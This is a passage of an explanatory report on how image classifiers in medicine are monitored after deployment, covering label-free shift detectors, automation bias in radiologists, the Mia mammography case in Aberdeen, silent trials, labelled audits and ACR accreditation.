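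The team tried this on CelebA, where classifiers often mislabel blond men. After 4,990 ordinary photographs, they began showing the classifier mostly blond men. The monitor's results matched those of a version with true labels fairly closely, although the error model explained only 35% of the variation in errors. An alternative based on the average predicted error responded much later.

The labelled source images included blond men, so the error model could learn that the classifier did badly on them. It would have no such examples of a lesion type missing from the source. In a large test on census records from different American states and years, the method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false.

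### A few labels and many unlabelled images

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine both kinds of data. A second model labels all the images, and a few true labels correct its mistakes. The estimate of the classifier's error rate is

η × (error on unlabelled images by the second model's labels) + (error on labelled images by true labels) − η × (error on labelled images by the second model's labels)

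where η controls how much the estimate relies on the second model. Suppose η is 1 and the second model's labels indicate an error rate of 12% on 1,500 unlabelled images. On 100 labelled images they indicate 14%, but the true rate is 29%. The second model is missing 15 points of error, so the estimate is 12 + 15 = 27%.

This estimate is right on average however poor the second model is, because the model's mistakes affect both sets of images equally and cancel out. A good model makes the estimate more precise, and the software can lower η towards zero if the model's labels are useless. The guarantee against false alarms holds for any kind of shift, but only if the labelled images come from the same population as the unlabelled ones, which they do not if doctors confirm only suspicious lesions.

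Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs with gradually increasing noise, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error rate passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which used only the labelled images, raised one at about step 800. Using unlabelled images reduced the number of labels needed from about 800 to about 760. A monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm during the test. All the monitors allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm, and allowing a lower probability would have delayed the alarms further.

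### What each method needs

| Method | Labels for new images | Other needs | Main assumption | How it can miss a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron | None | Training images and retraining for each batch | Correct labels for the same images have not changed | All rivals rely on the same shortcut |
| D3M | None | A probabilistic last layer and careful tuning | Failures make the classifier less certain | Confident mistakes |
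| Suitability filter | None to run it, some for its guarantee | Extra labelled source images | The correctness predictor is calibrated on the new images | Accuracy falls much more than the estimate |
| Error model of Amoukou and colleagues | None | Labelled source images to train the model | False flags do not become more common | A kind of mistake absent from the source |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas's error tracking | Every monitored image | Labelled source images | Monitored images represent the rest | A long good record delays the alarm |
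| WATCH | Every monitored image | Estimated weights for the source images | The weights are right for mild shifts | Labels arrive late or never |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | A few at each step | A second model to label images | Labelled images represent the rest | A long good record delays the alarm |

The first four methods cannot detect a pure concept shift, but the other three can.

At the invented skin-lesion clinic, D3M might well raise an alarm on a large batch, since average confidence fell slightly. The suitability filter with a five-point margin would pass the classifier. The betting scheme would need a dermatologist to label about 20 photographs, but it would respond to the fall in accuracy whatever its cause.

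## Why do people go on trusting a classifier that is failing?

When a classifier fails without setting off an alarm, people have to notice the wrong answers themselves. They often don't, partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to favour suggestions from an automated system. When a classifier moves to a new setting, four things can sustain misplaced trust in it: an accuracy figure measured elsewhere, confident outputs, a lack of feedback, and a monitor that raises no alarm.

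Some of the evidence comes from working clinicians who read selected test images, so their answers affected no patients. The rest comes from laboratory tasks in which students or online volunteers, for example, named the city in a photograph.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a grade for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

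| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have performed without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. But that error rate is more plausible for a classifier under distribution shift. At the invented skin-lesion clinic, 29% of the labels are wrong, and the classifier's errors also come after a good record, in this case elsewhere.

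Experience can protect readers from trusting a wrong AI result. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable in both cases. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also identifies young doctors as the most vulnerable.

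AI can also make people surer of their answers without changing them. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents sometimes kept their grade for a mammogram but changed their confidence in it. The main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

### An accuracy figure from another setting

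The skin-lesion clinic has only the accuracy figure in the company's brochure. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how such a figure affects trust. They asked 1,994 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. For each of 40 dates, the workers made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own.

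The researchers told some workers that the model had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of an earlier group of people, and gave others no accuracy figure. Everyone saw the same predictions for the 40 dates. Workers who had heard 90% or 95% generally switched to the model's answer more often than the rest.

Halfway through, all the workers learned that the model had correctly predicted 80% of the first 20 dates. The stated figure still affected them, but less. It explained about 6% of the variation in switching before this feedback and 1.4% after it. Paying a bonus for correct answers made no significant difference.

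A follow-up with 757 people included a model that was right about only 55% of the first 20 dates. Once people knew this, whether they had first heard 60% or 90% no longer made a measurable difference. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, the stated figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%, and they still had some effect after equally poor results. People therefore largely correct for a misleading figure once they see how the model performs in practice, but the skin-lesion clinic never sees how its model performs.

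Explaining the accuracy figure better may not solve the problem. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that familiar analogies could help people understand a system's stated accuracy, but that this did not necessarily improve how they relied on the system.

A single accuracy figure may not apply to everyone who uses the same machine. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the operator.

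### Confidence scores

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, studied whether people notice when an AI is overconfident. They asked 126 people to say which of three cities a photograph showed. Each person answered, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

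Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. As a group, the 42 trusted it about as much as others trusted the well-calibrated AI, and they adopted more wrong suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 7.2 points with the AI's help, compared with 11.9 points for people with the well-calibrated AI. Underconfidence did similar harm, because people rejected too many correct suggestions and gained only 6.5 points. The overconfident AI's scores were 10 points too high on average, while those at the skin-lesion clinic are 19 points too high.

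In a second experiment, the team told participants how well calibrated the AI was and gave them feedback after every practice photograph. This time 31 of 42 recognised the overconfidence and adopted fewer wrong suggestions. But they also came to distrust the AI's predictions and rejected more of the correct ones, so their results did not improve significantly.

*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports a similar trade-off from displaying confidence. People who saw the AI's confidence over-relied on the AI less often but under-relied on it more often. When both the person and the AI had misplaced confidence, the person hardly ever reached the right final answer.

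*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou) presents early evidence that people can do better when an AI appears more confident than it should be. This makes sense if people otherwise give good advice too little weight. But it would be dangerous to keep the inflated confidence in a new domain, where the advice may no longer be good.

### Heatmaps

Some products also display a saliency map, or *heatmap*. A radiologist might use one to notice that a classifier is responding to a chest tube instead of a lung.

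*AI can mislead radiologists*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, reports an experiment led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI suggestions, then with suggestions and heatmaps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the suggested grades up or down by one category. When readers saw an altered suggestion before making up their minds, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them.

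That is a large improvement, but three features of the experiment make it hard to apply to a failing classifier:

- Everyone saw the heatmaps last, so practice with the AI may account for some of the improvement.
- The researchers changed the suggestion after the AI had computed it. If the heatmap still reflected the original output, it could help readers to see that something was wrong. When the classifier itself is wrong, the label and the heatmap come from the same faulty network.
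- Half the mammograms showed cancer, far more than in screening.

Laboratory studies of explanations are less encouraging. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that visual explanations did not significantly improve how well people distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), volunteers who saw uninformative heatmaps while trying to learn how an image classifier made its decisions predicted its answers less well than those who saw none. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that adding explanations to the AI's answer did not make people more accurate, although their confidence rose.

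In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing, and advises residents to treat it as a reason to look again. He also advises them to form their own reading before they open the AI's output, but his experiment only weakly supports this. Readers who had already made a correct assessment changed it to match an altered suggestion in 33.9% of cases, compared with 36.1% for those who saw the suggestion first.

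### When the right answer never arrives

People can learn to discount an overconfident AI if they see the right answers. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 online participants judged whether an AI was right about which colour had the most dots in an animation. There were equal numbers of each colour, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. Participants learned after each of 50 judgements whether they had been correct. With an overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten.

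Some patterns were harder to learn. When high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants never learned to judge it well.

Without feedback, people look for other signs of quality. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, repeated the speed-dating task with three models and 301 people, who weren't told which predictions were right. All three models correctly predicted 70% of the first 20 dates, which most people judged with confidence. But one model agreed with the majority of people 40% of the time, another 70% and the third 100%.

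People thought the models that agreed with them more often were more accurate. On ten later dates, all three models made the same predictions, but people still followed the model with the highest agreement more than the one with the lowest, even when it was wrong. In a second experiment, with 466 people, agreement had no consistent effect once people saw the model's accuracy on the first 20 dates.

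A person's agreement with a classifier is a poor guide to whether it works if both make the same mistakes. A doctor who thinks that small, round, bright lesions look harmless would agree with the errors that Bungert and colleagues' network made on such lesions, and would take them as further evidence that it works.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested an extreme case with language models, which, unlike image classifiers, can argue for their answers. Participants discussed reasoning questions with a model that was either always right or always wrong in the first four conversations. With feedback, they went along with the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they went along with the reliable model 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48% of the time, so they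 had not learned which one to trust. Trust usually started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

Feedback may still fail to change what people do. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways this can happen: people don't change their beliefs about the AI, change them too little, or change them but go on relying on it as before.

A classifier's failure can go unnoticed when people check only some of its predictions. Suppose a clinic sees 50 melanomas in every 1,000 lesions and biopsies only the lesions that the classifier flags as malignant. At first the classifier flags 100 lesions, and biopsies find melanoma in 40 of them. After a change of camera it flags 50, and biopsies find melanoma in 20. Biopsies confirm 40% of the flagged lesions both times, but the number of missed melanomas has risen from 10 to 30. Staff might notice that the classifier is flagging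 fewer lesions, but they could conclude that their patients are healthier.

### What a monitor's silence is worth

A clinic may also take comfort from monitoring software that has raised no alarm. How much comfort it should take depends on how likely a harmful shift was to begin with (the *prior probability*, p), on the monitor's power b and on its false-alarm rate a. By Bayes' rule,

P(harmful shift | silence) = p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

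Suppose the probability p of a harmful shift is 20%, and the monitor catches half of all harmful shifts and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of 1,000 such clinics, 200 have a harmful shift, and the monitor misses it at 100 of them. The other 800 have no harmful shift, and the monitor stays silent at 760. A harmful shift is therefore present at 100 of the 860 clinics with no alarm, so the absence of an alarm lowers the probability from 20% to about 12%.

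The table shows the probability that remains after silence for monitors with different power, all with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Power of the monitor | Prior 5% | Prior 20% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |
| 80% | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 50% | 3% | 12% | 34% |
| 25% | 4% | 16% | 44% |
| 5% | 5% | 20% | 50% |

Tests on small batches often have low power. In mammography, output tests caught only 25% of scanner changes. If all those changes were harmful, the absence of an alarm would reduce a 20% risk of failure only to 16%. In the last row, the monitor raises an alarm no more often when the classifier is failing than when it isn't, as happens under pure concept shift, so the absence of an alarm is no evidence that the classifier is working.

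Repeated batches without an alarm are more reassuring only if the monitor has an independent chance to catch the failure each time. With 50% power and independent tests, five silent batches in a row would reduce a 20% risk that the classifier is failing to 1%. But suppose the monitor has 95% power against half of the harmful shifts, such as blur, and only 5% against the other half, such as shifts that make the classifier confidently wrong because it relies on a shortcut. Its average power is still 50%, and one silent batch still leaves a risk of 12%. After five silent batches the risk is 11%, because nearly all the remaining failures are of the kind the monitor rarely detects.

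People seem to take silence as a good sign, at least for single images. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the product missed. Working alone, the median reader found 71% of these, or about ten. With the AI, the median was 39%, or five to six.

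The readers' eyes also stopped slightly less often on the missed cancers, at 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, but the number of cancers they found fell much more.

The same readers were better at resisting the product's false marks. On 14 images where it wrongly marked something, the share they correctly judged normal rose from 21% to 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the product marked three regions, none with a score above 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when working alone, but two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them. Both results would follow if the AI made readers less willing to call anything suspicious.

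A reassuring message can have a similar effect. In an online study of health software, *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), people trusted a prediction more when a score indicated that the data resembled the model's training data, and less when it did not. Both studies concern single predictions, so they are only indirect evidence of how staff interpret a hospital-wide monitor that raises no alarm.

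### When people trust too little

People also reject good advice. Yin and colleagues describe earlier experiments on *algorithm aversion*, in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperformed human predictions. Volunteers in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* knew that their AI had been right about 76% of the time. They scored 37.0% alone and 49.8% after seeing its answers, so they would have scored higher by copying it. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, lists both automation bias and algorithm aversion as concerns.

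A working paper by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, quoted in *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, found that radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight compared with their own. They also failed to allow for the overlap between the two, so agreement with the AI seemed stronger evidence than it was. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a later online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too weakly to AI predictions but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The same person can therefore undervalue an AI in general and still fail to check its most confident mistakes.

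A classifier that makes many errors can still make its users more accurate on average. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If these effects held for the skin-lesion classifier, doctors would gain about 12 points at the source, where the classifier is right 92% of the time, and about 8 at the clinic, where it is right 71% of the time. But an average gain can hide serious harm, and students in the radiography study became 3.4 points less accurate on images that showed disease.

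Some warnings do improve how people rely on AI. Vicente and Matute (2026) report in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's biases in three experiments in a medical setting. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, volunteers adjusted an algorithm's numerical predictions. They should have adjusted more for *outliers*, cases unlike the training data, but they treated outliers and ordinary cases too similarly. Labelling only the outliers brought their answers 35% closer to the best possible ones, and labelling both kinds of case brought them 49% closer.

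A clinic could attach similar labels to photographs, depending on whether an out-of-distribution detector flags them. The labels would not help with a malignant lesion that looks like an ordinary benign one, and "ordinary case" would be one more reason to believe the classifier's wrong diagnosis.

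## How are image classifiers watched after deployment?

Mia is a commercial AI product that scores each screening mammogram and recommends recalling the woman for more tests if the score reaches a threshold. A team in Aberdeen ran it on 55,916 past screens from north-east Scotland, where the screening service had recalled 5.0% of the women. At the vendor's preset threshold, Mia would have recommended recalling 47.7%.

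Mia's scores still ranked the mammograms well, with an AUROC of 95%, but they were too high for the threshold. All five X-ray machines were a model that nobody had tested Mia on before. The vendor, Kheiron, used a sample of the local images to set a higher threshold. This revealed that Mia's recall rate had jumped partway through the period on four of the machines, on a different date for each. The dates matched a software upgrade to the machines, while Mia itself had not changed.

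| Monthly recall rate | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, with the first local threshold | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

When Mia used separate thresholds for the old and new software, its recall rate fell to 13.0% on screens that had not been used to set the thresholds. It flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that the service had found among the women screened. The first human reader had flagged 261 of these cancers and recalled only 5.4% of the women.

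The evaluation used old images, so it affected no patients. In live use, staff would soon have noticed that recalls had tripled. If the upgrade had instead lowered Mia's scores, the fall in recalls might have looked like an improvement.

### Testing on local images first

The Aberdeen team ran a local test, in which a clinic tries a product on its own past images, with known outcomes, before relying on it. An American College of Radiology official quoted in *Radiologists look to vet AI tools* (Becker's Hospital Review) considers local tests necessary even for products cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices.

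Large tests elsewhere can't replace local testing. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023), whose corresponding author worked for Kheiron, simulated the use of Mia on 275,900 mammograms, but the preset threshold still failed in Aberdeen. Adjusting the threshold locally helps with other products too. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that setting a separate threshold for each of three devices cut the number of mammograms an AI flagged by nearly a third. Even then, the AI would have sent at least twice as many cases to the radiologists' joint review as the existing screening programme did.

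Setting a threshold takes many labelled images, because cancer is rare among the women screened. Kheiron received 16,204 screens from Aberdeen, including 200 with confirmed cancer. At that population's cancer rate, a service would have to screen about 25,000 women to find 200 cancers. The images taken after the upgrade included so few cancers that the team had to supply 35 more.

A local test also covers only the machines and settings in use when the images were taken. If the Aberdeen test had ended before the first upgrade, the resulting threshold would have worked until the upgrade and then caused far too many women to be recalled.

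### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the product runs on current patients' images, but its output does not affect their care. The trial can reveal problems with today's machines, settings and image transfers that a test on old images would miss.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes two tests of Google's mammography AI. The researchers first evaluated it on 115,973 mammograms from five services of Britain's National Health Service, then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without affecting care. Even after the large first test, the new cases revealed a distribution shift, and the threshold needed recalibrating.

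The main weakness of a silent trial is that patients flagged only by the AI get no further tests. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) covers eight months in which Mia ran silently alongside the two human readers in South Birmingham. The readers recalled 416 women, of whom 78 had breast cancer. Staff could re-examine the mammograms of women flagged only by Mia, but this gives weaker evidence than a biopsy. If both the AI and the readers miss a cancer, it may be found only when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screen. The first part of the Google evaluation therefore followed women for 39 months.

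A silent trial doesn't test how doctors behave once they can see the AI's answers, so its results don't reflect automation bias. It also doesn't evaluate upgrades made after it ends.

### Tracking what goes in and what comes out

Monitoring can continue after the trial, and the easiest kind needs no labels. Medical image files have a header that records details such as the machine's model and software version. The Aberdeen team found the upgrade through these headers, and a hospital could use them to trigger a new local test whenever a version number changes.

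Hospitals can also look for differences between machines before any patient is affected. In Britain, staff regularly X-ray a standard test object, called a *phantom*, to check the quality of mammography machines. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) used these images and their headers to look for differences in settings that might affect AI software. Because a phantom's structure stays the same, a change in its image points to the machine rather than the patients. An audit of settings can identify machines worth testing, but it can't measure how much a difference affects a particular classifier.

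The classifier can change as well. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that the vendors of approved mammography products regularly update them. A hospital therefore needs to record the classifier's version along with the scanner's.

Staff can monitor a classifier's output by counting how many images it flags. Suppose it normally flags 11% of mammograms. In a batch of 100, staff would expect about 11 flags, with a standard deviation of 3. If they investigate whenever there are more than 20, well under 1% of batches will cause a false alarm. After an upgrade that raises the rate to 30%, about 98% of batches will exceed the limit. One of the Aberdeen machines would produce 100 screens in a week or two, so this simple count would have caught the upgrade quickly. The statistical alarms described earlier are meant to detect subtler changes in the same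 data.

The count has to be kept separately for each machine. If an upgrade affects only one machine in five, a rise from 11% to 30% on that machine raises the overall rate to only about 15%.

A steady rate of flags is weak evidence that nothing has changed. A classifier might flag 50 of every 1,000 women both before and after a change, but catch eight cancers before it and only four after. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists other things to track, including missing values, performance in patient subgroups and how often staff override the AI. Overrides can reveal mistakes that a count of flags would miss, but a low override rate can mean either that the classifier is right or that staff have stopped checking it.

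### Comparing the AI with radiologists' reports

Radiologists already write a report on most scans, so hospitals can use these reports as a cheap source of labels. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry does this. A language model reads each report, with the patient's identity removed, and extracts a label such as "bleeding" or "no bleeding". The registry measures how often the imaging AI's output matches these labels and compares the result with results from other hospitals using AI for the same purpose. Staff can then examine the cases that don't match.

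A radiologist's report is an opinion and can be wrong. In the Google evaluation, the first reader caught 43.7% of the cancers that came to light over 39 months, while the AI caught 54.1%. If the first reader's opinions had served as the true labels, the AI would have been marked wrong for finding cancers that the reader missed, and cancers that both missed would have counted as correct answers.

Researchers who need better labels add a second reading. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, compared an AI that detects brain bleeds with the original reports on 2,960 scans. They judged both against a consensus of the report and a new reading by a radiologist with seven years' experience.

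Reports have other problems as labels. Radiologists often express doubt, and someone has to decide whether "cannot exclude a small bleed" means yes or no. Radiologists may also leave out a finding that is irrelevant to the referring doctor's question, and the language model may misread the report.

The most serious problem arises when radiologists see the AI's answer before they write the report. Suppose a classifier answers a yes-or-no question, and the radiologists' reports are correct for 95% of the scans it gets right. If the radiologists work independently, their reports are also correct for 95% of the scans it gets wrong. Now suppose they see its answer first and repeat half of its mistakes.

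| True accuracy of the classifier | Agreement with independent reports | Agreement when radiologists repeat half its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 90.5% |
| 80% | 77% | 86% |
| 70% | 68% | 81.5% |

When the AI's accuracy falls by 20 points, its agreement with independent reports falls by 18, but its agreement with reports influenced by its answers falls by only nine. Mistakes that the AI and the radiologist share produce no mismatch, so examining mismatches would not reveal them. A hospital could reduce this problem by having radiologists report a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's answer.

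### A second set of models

Most of the methods described earlier for detecting mistakes need the classifier's probabilities or features. Commercial products often provide only a yes or no, and hospitals can't look inside them. To check such a product, Fang, Johnston and colleagues at Stanford trained five networks of different designs to detect bleeding in the brain on CT scans (*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, 2025). Each new scan goes to the product and to all five networks, and the software counts how many of the networks agree with the product.

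The count determines how far a radiologist is advised to trust the product's answer:

| Product's answer | More confidence | No change | Less confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | All 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0 to 2 agree |
| No bleeding | All 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agree |

The team tested the method on 2,919 scans with an FDA-cleared product:

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
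| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 scans | 138 scans |
| At least one network disagreed | 848 scans | 454 scans |

The product was wrong on 20% of all scans, but on only 8.5% of those where all five networks agreed with it, so agreement is useful information. All five networks still agreed with 138 of the product's wrong answers. Fang and colleagues describe these as a small percentage of cases, about 4%, but they make up 23% of the product's 592 mistakes, and on those scans the radiologist would have been told to be more confident in a wrong answer. Most involved very faint bleeding, or features that closely resembled it.

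The benefit of the warnings also depends on how common bleeding is. Fang and colleagues calculated how much accuracy would improve if radiologists corrected every mistake the method flagged. When the product reported bleeding, the gain in accuracy was much larger than the share of false alarms, whether 5%, 15% or 30% of patients had a bleed. When it reported no bleeding and only 5% of patients had a bleed, the warnings raised accuracy by just 0.4%, while 1.4% of cases were false alarms. There was little to gain in that case because 98% of the product's negative answers were already correct. The calculation assumes that radiologists act correctly on every warning, which the team did not test.

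Training the five networks required labelled scans, and their performance improved until the training set reached about 10,000 scans. A hospital that wanted to monitor a product for another condition would need a new set of labelled scans. Fang and colleagues suggest using a language model to extract the labels from radiology reports, but errors in the reports would carry over into the monitoring networks' training labels.

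They also propose tracking the level of agreement between the product and the five networks over weeks or months, since a fall might mean that new patients or scanner settings have made the product less accurate. Agreement would not fall if a change misled the product and the networks in the same way.

### What a labelled audit costs

An audit measures accuracy directly. Experts label a random sample of recent images without seeing the classifier's answers, and staff compare the two. If the true accuracy is a and the audit covers n images, the 95% margin of error is about

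m = 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

Solving for n gives the number of labels needed for a chosen margin:

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / m²

The table applies this to a classifier with 90% accuracy and assumes that an expert takes two minutes per image.

| Margin of error | Random labelled images | Expert's time |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | about 138 | 5 hours |
| ±3 points | about 384 | 13 hours |
| ±2 points | about 865 | 29 hours |
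| ±1 point | about 3,460 | 115 hours |

Halving an audit's margin of error takes four times as many labels, but a rough audit is often enough. With 138 labels, or about five hours of a dermatologist's time, the hypothetical skin-lesion clinic could measure its accuracy to within eight percentage points, close enough to detect the fall in accuracy. The number of labels needed doesn't depend on how many images the clinic processes, so an audit takes a smaller share of a large hospital's resources than of a small one's.

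These figures apply to one period and one group of images. Auditing each of five machines to within five points would take about 690 labels, and the hospital would have to repeat the audit after each upgrade. A larger sample will not correct for the experts' own mistakes. Having two experts label each image, and a third where they disagree, improves the labels but more than doubles the cost.

Audits are much harder in screening, where overall accuracy means little. In Aberdeen, 0.8% of the women had a cancer that screening detected, so a program that called every woman healthy would have been right about more than 99% of them. Auditors need to measure sensitivity instead, and only women with cancer count toward it. A random sample of 865 mammograms would include about seven cancers. If the classifier found six of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 42% to almost 100%.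 Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within five points takes about 138 cancers, or roughly 17,000 random mammograms.

Checking only the flagged images would not reveal missed cancers. With its final thresholds, Mia passed 39,548 mammograms in Aberdeen, including 26 in which the screening service had found cancer. An auditor would have to examine about 1,500 of the passed mammograms to find one missed cancer. Screening services can instead link their images to later diagnoses. This takes less expert time, but the results may take years.

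### Rules and accreditation

Approval to sell a device does not prove that it will keep working at a particular hospital. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined the AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients and then follows them over time. Three had been tested on patient outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. The search covered registered trials and published papers, so it would have missed a hospital's unpublished local tests.

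According to Fang and colleagues, the FDA has proposed a "lifecycle" approach that keeps evaluating AI devices after they enter use, including through continuous monitoring. In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on how their devices perform after sale, and the AI Act of 2024 places a similar duty on providers of high-risk AI systems.

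A manufacturer needs help from hospitals to fulfil such a duty well. Kheiron could set new thresholds for Aberdeen only after the local team supplied images with known outcomes. Some vendors offer monitoring services for their own products, but they have a commercial interest in results that make those products look reliable.

Hospitals' own arrangements for monitoring AI after deployment are poorly documented. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to oversee the AI after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live. The finding doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because some of the hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies did not mention,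 especially if the studies focused mainly on how the AI was developed.

The ACR has begun to set standards for hospitals. In 2026 its council approved a *practice parameter* for imaging AI, a document that sets out how a facility should choose, test and monitor these products. It asks facilities to:

- form a group of clinical, technical and compliance leaders to oversee AI
- keep a list of every AI product in use, with its version and purpose
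- test each product locally before use
- monitor its performance and safety in use
- define "stop rules", which state in advance when to stop using it.

A stop rule for the skin-lesion clinic might be to switch the classifier off if its accuracy in an audit falls below 85%. Agreeing on the figure in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away, but the rule works only if someone carries out the audit.

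The ACR already gives its ARCH-AI designation to facilities that follow such practices. On 1 December 2026 it announced a full accreditation programme, described in Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). The programme will assess how facilities oversee their AI, test it locally, train staff and monitor performance. It will cover products the FDA regulates and some it does not.

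Accreditation of this kind assesses the facility's procedures, not the accuracy of each classifier. A facility could have a well-run monitoring system and still miss a large fall in accuracy if it compares its AI only with reports written by radiologists who have seen the AI's answers. The programme starts with 10 pilot sites in early 2027, so it will be some time before anyone can judge how much it helps. The Assess-AI registry is also at an early stage. Radiology Business' undated article *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that four health systems are fully connected to the registry and dozens more are preparing to join.
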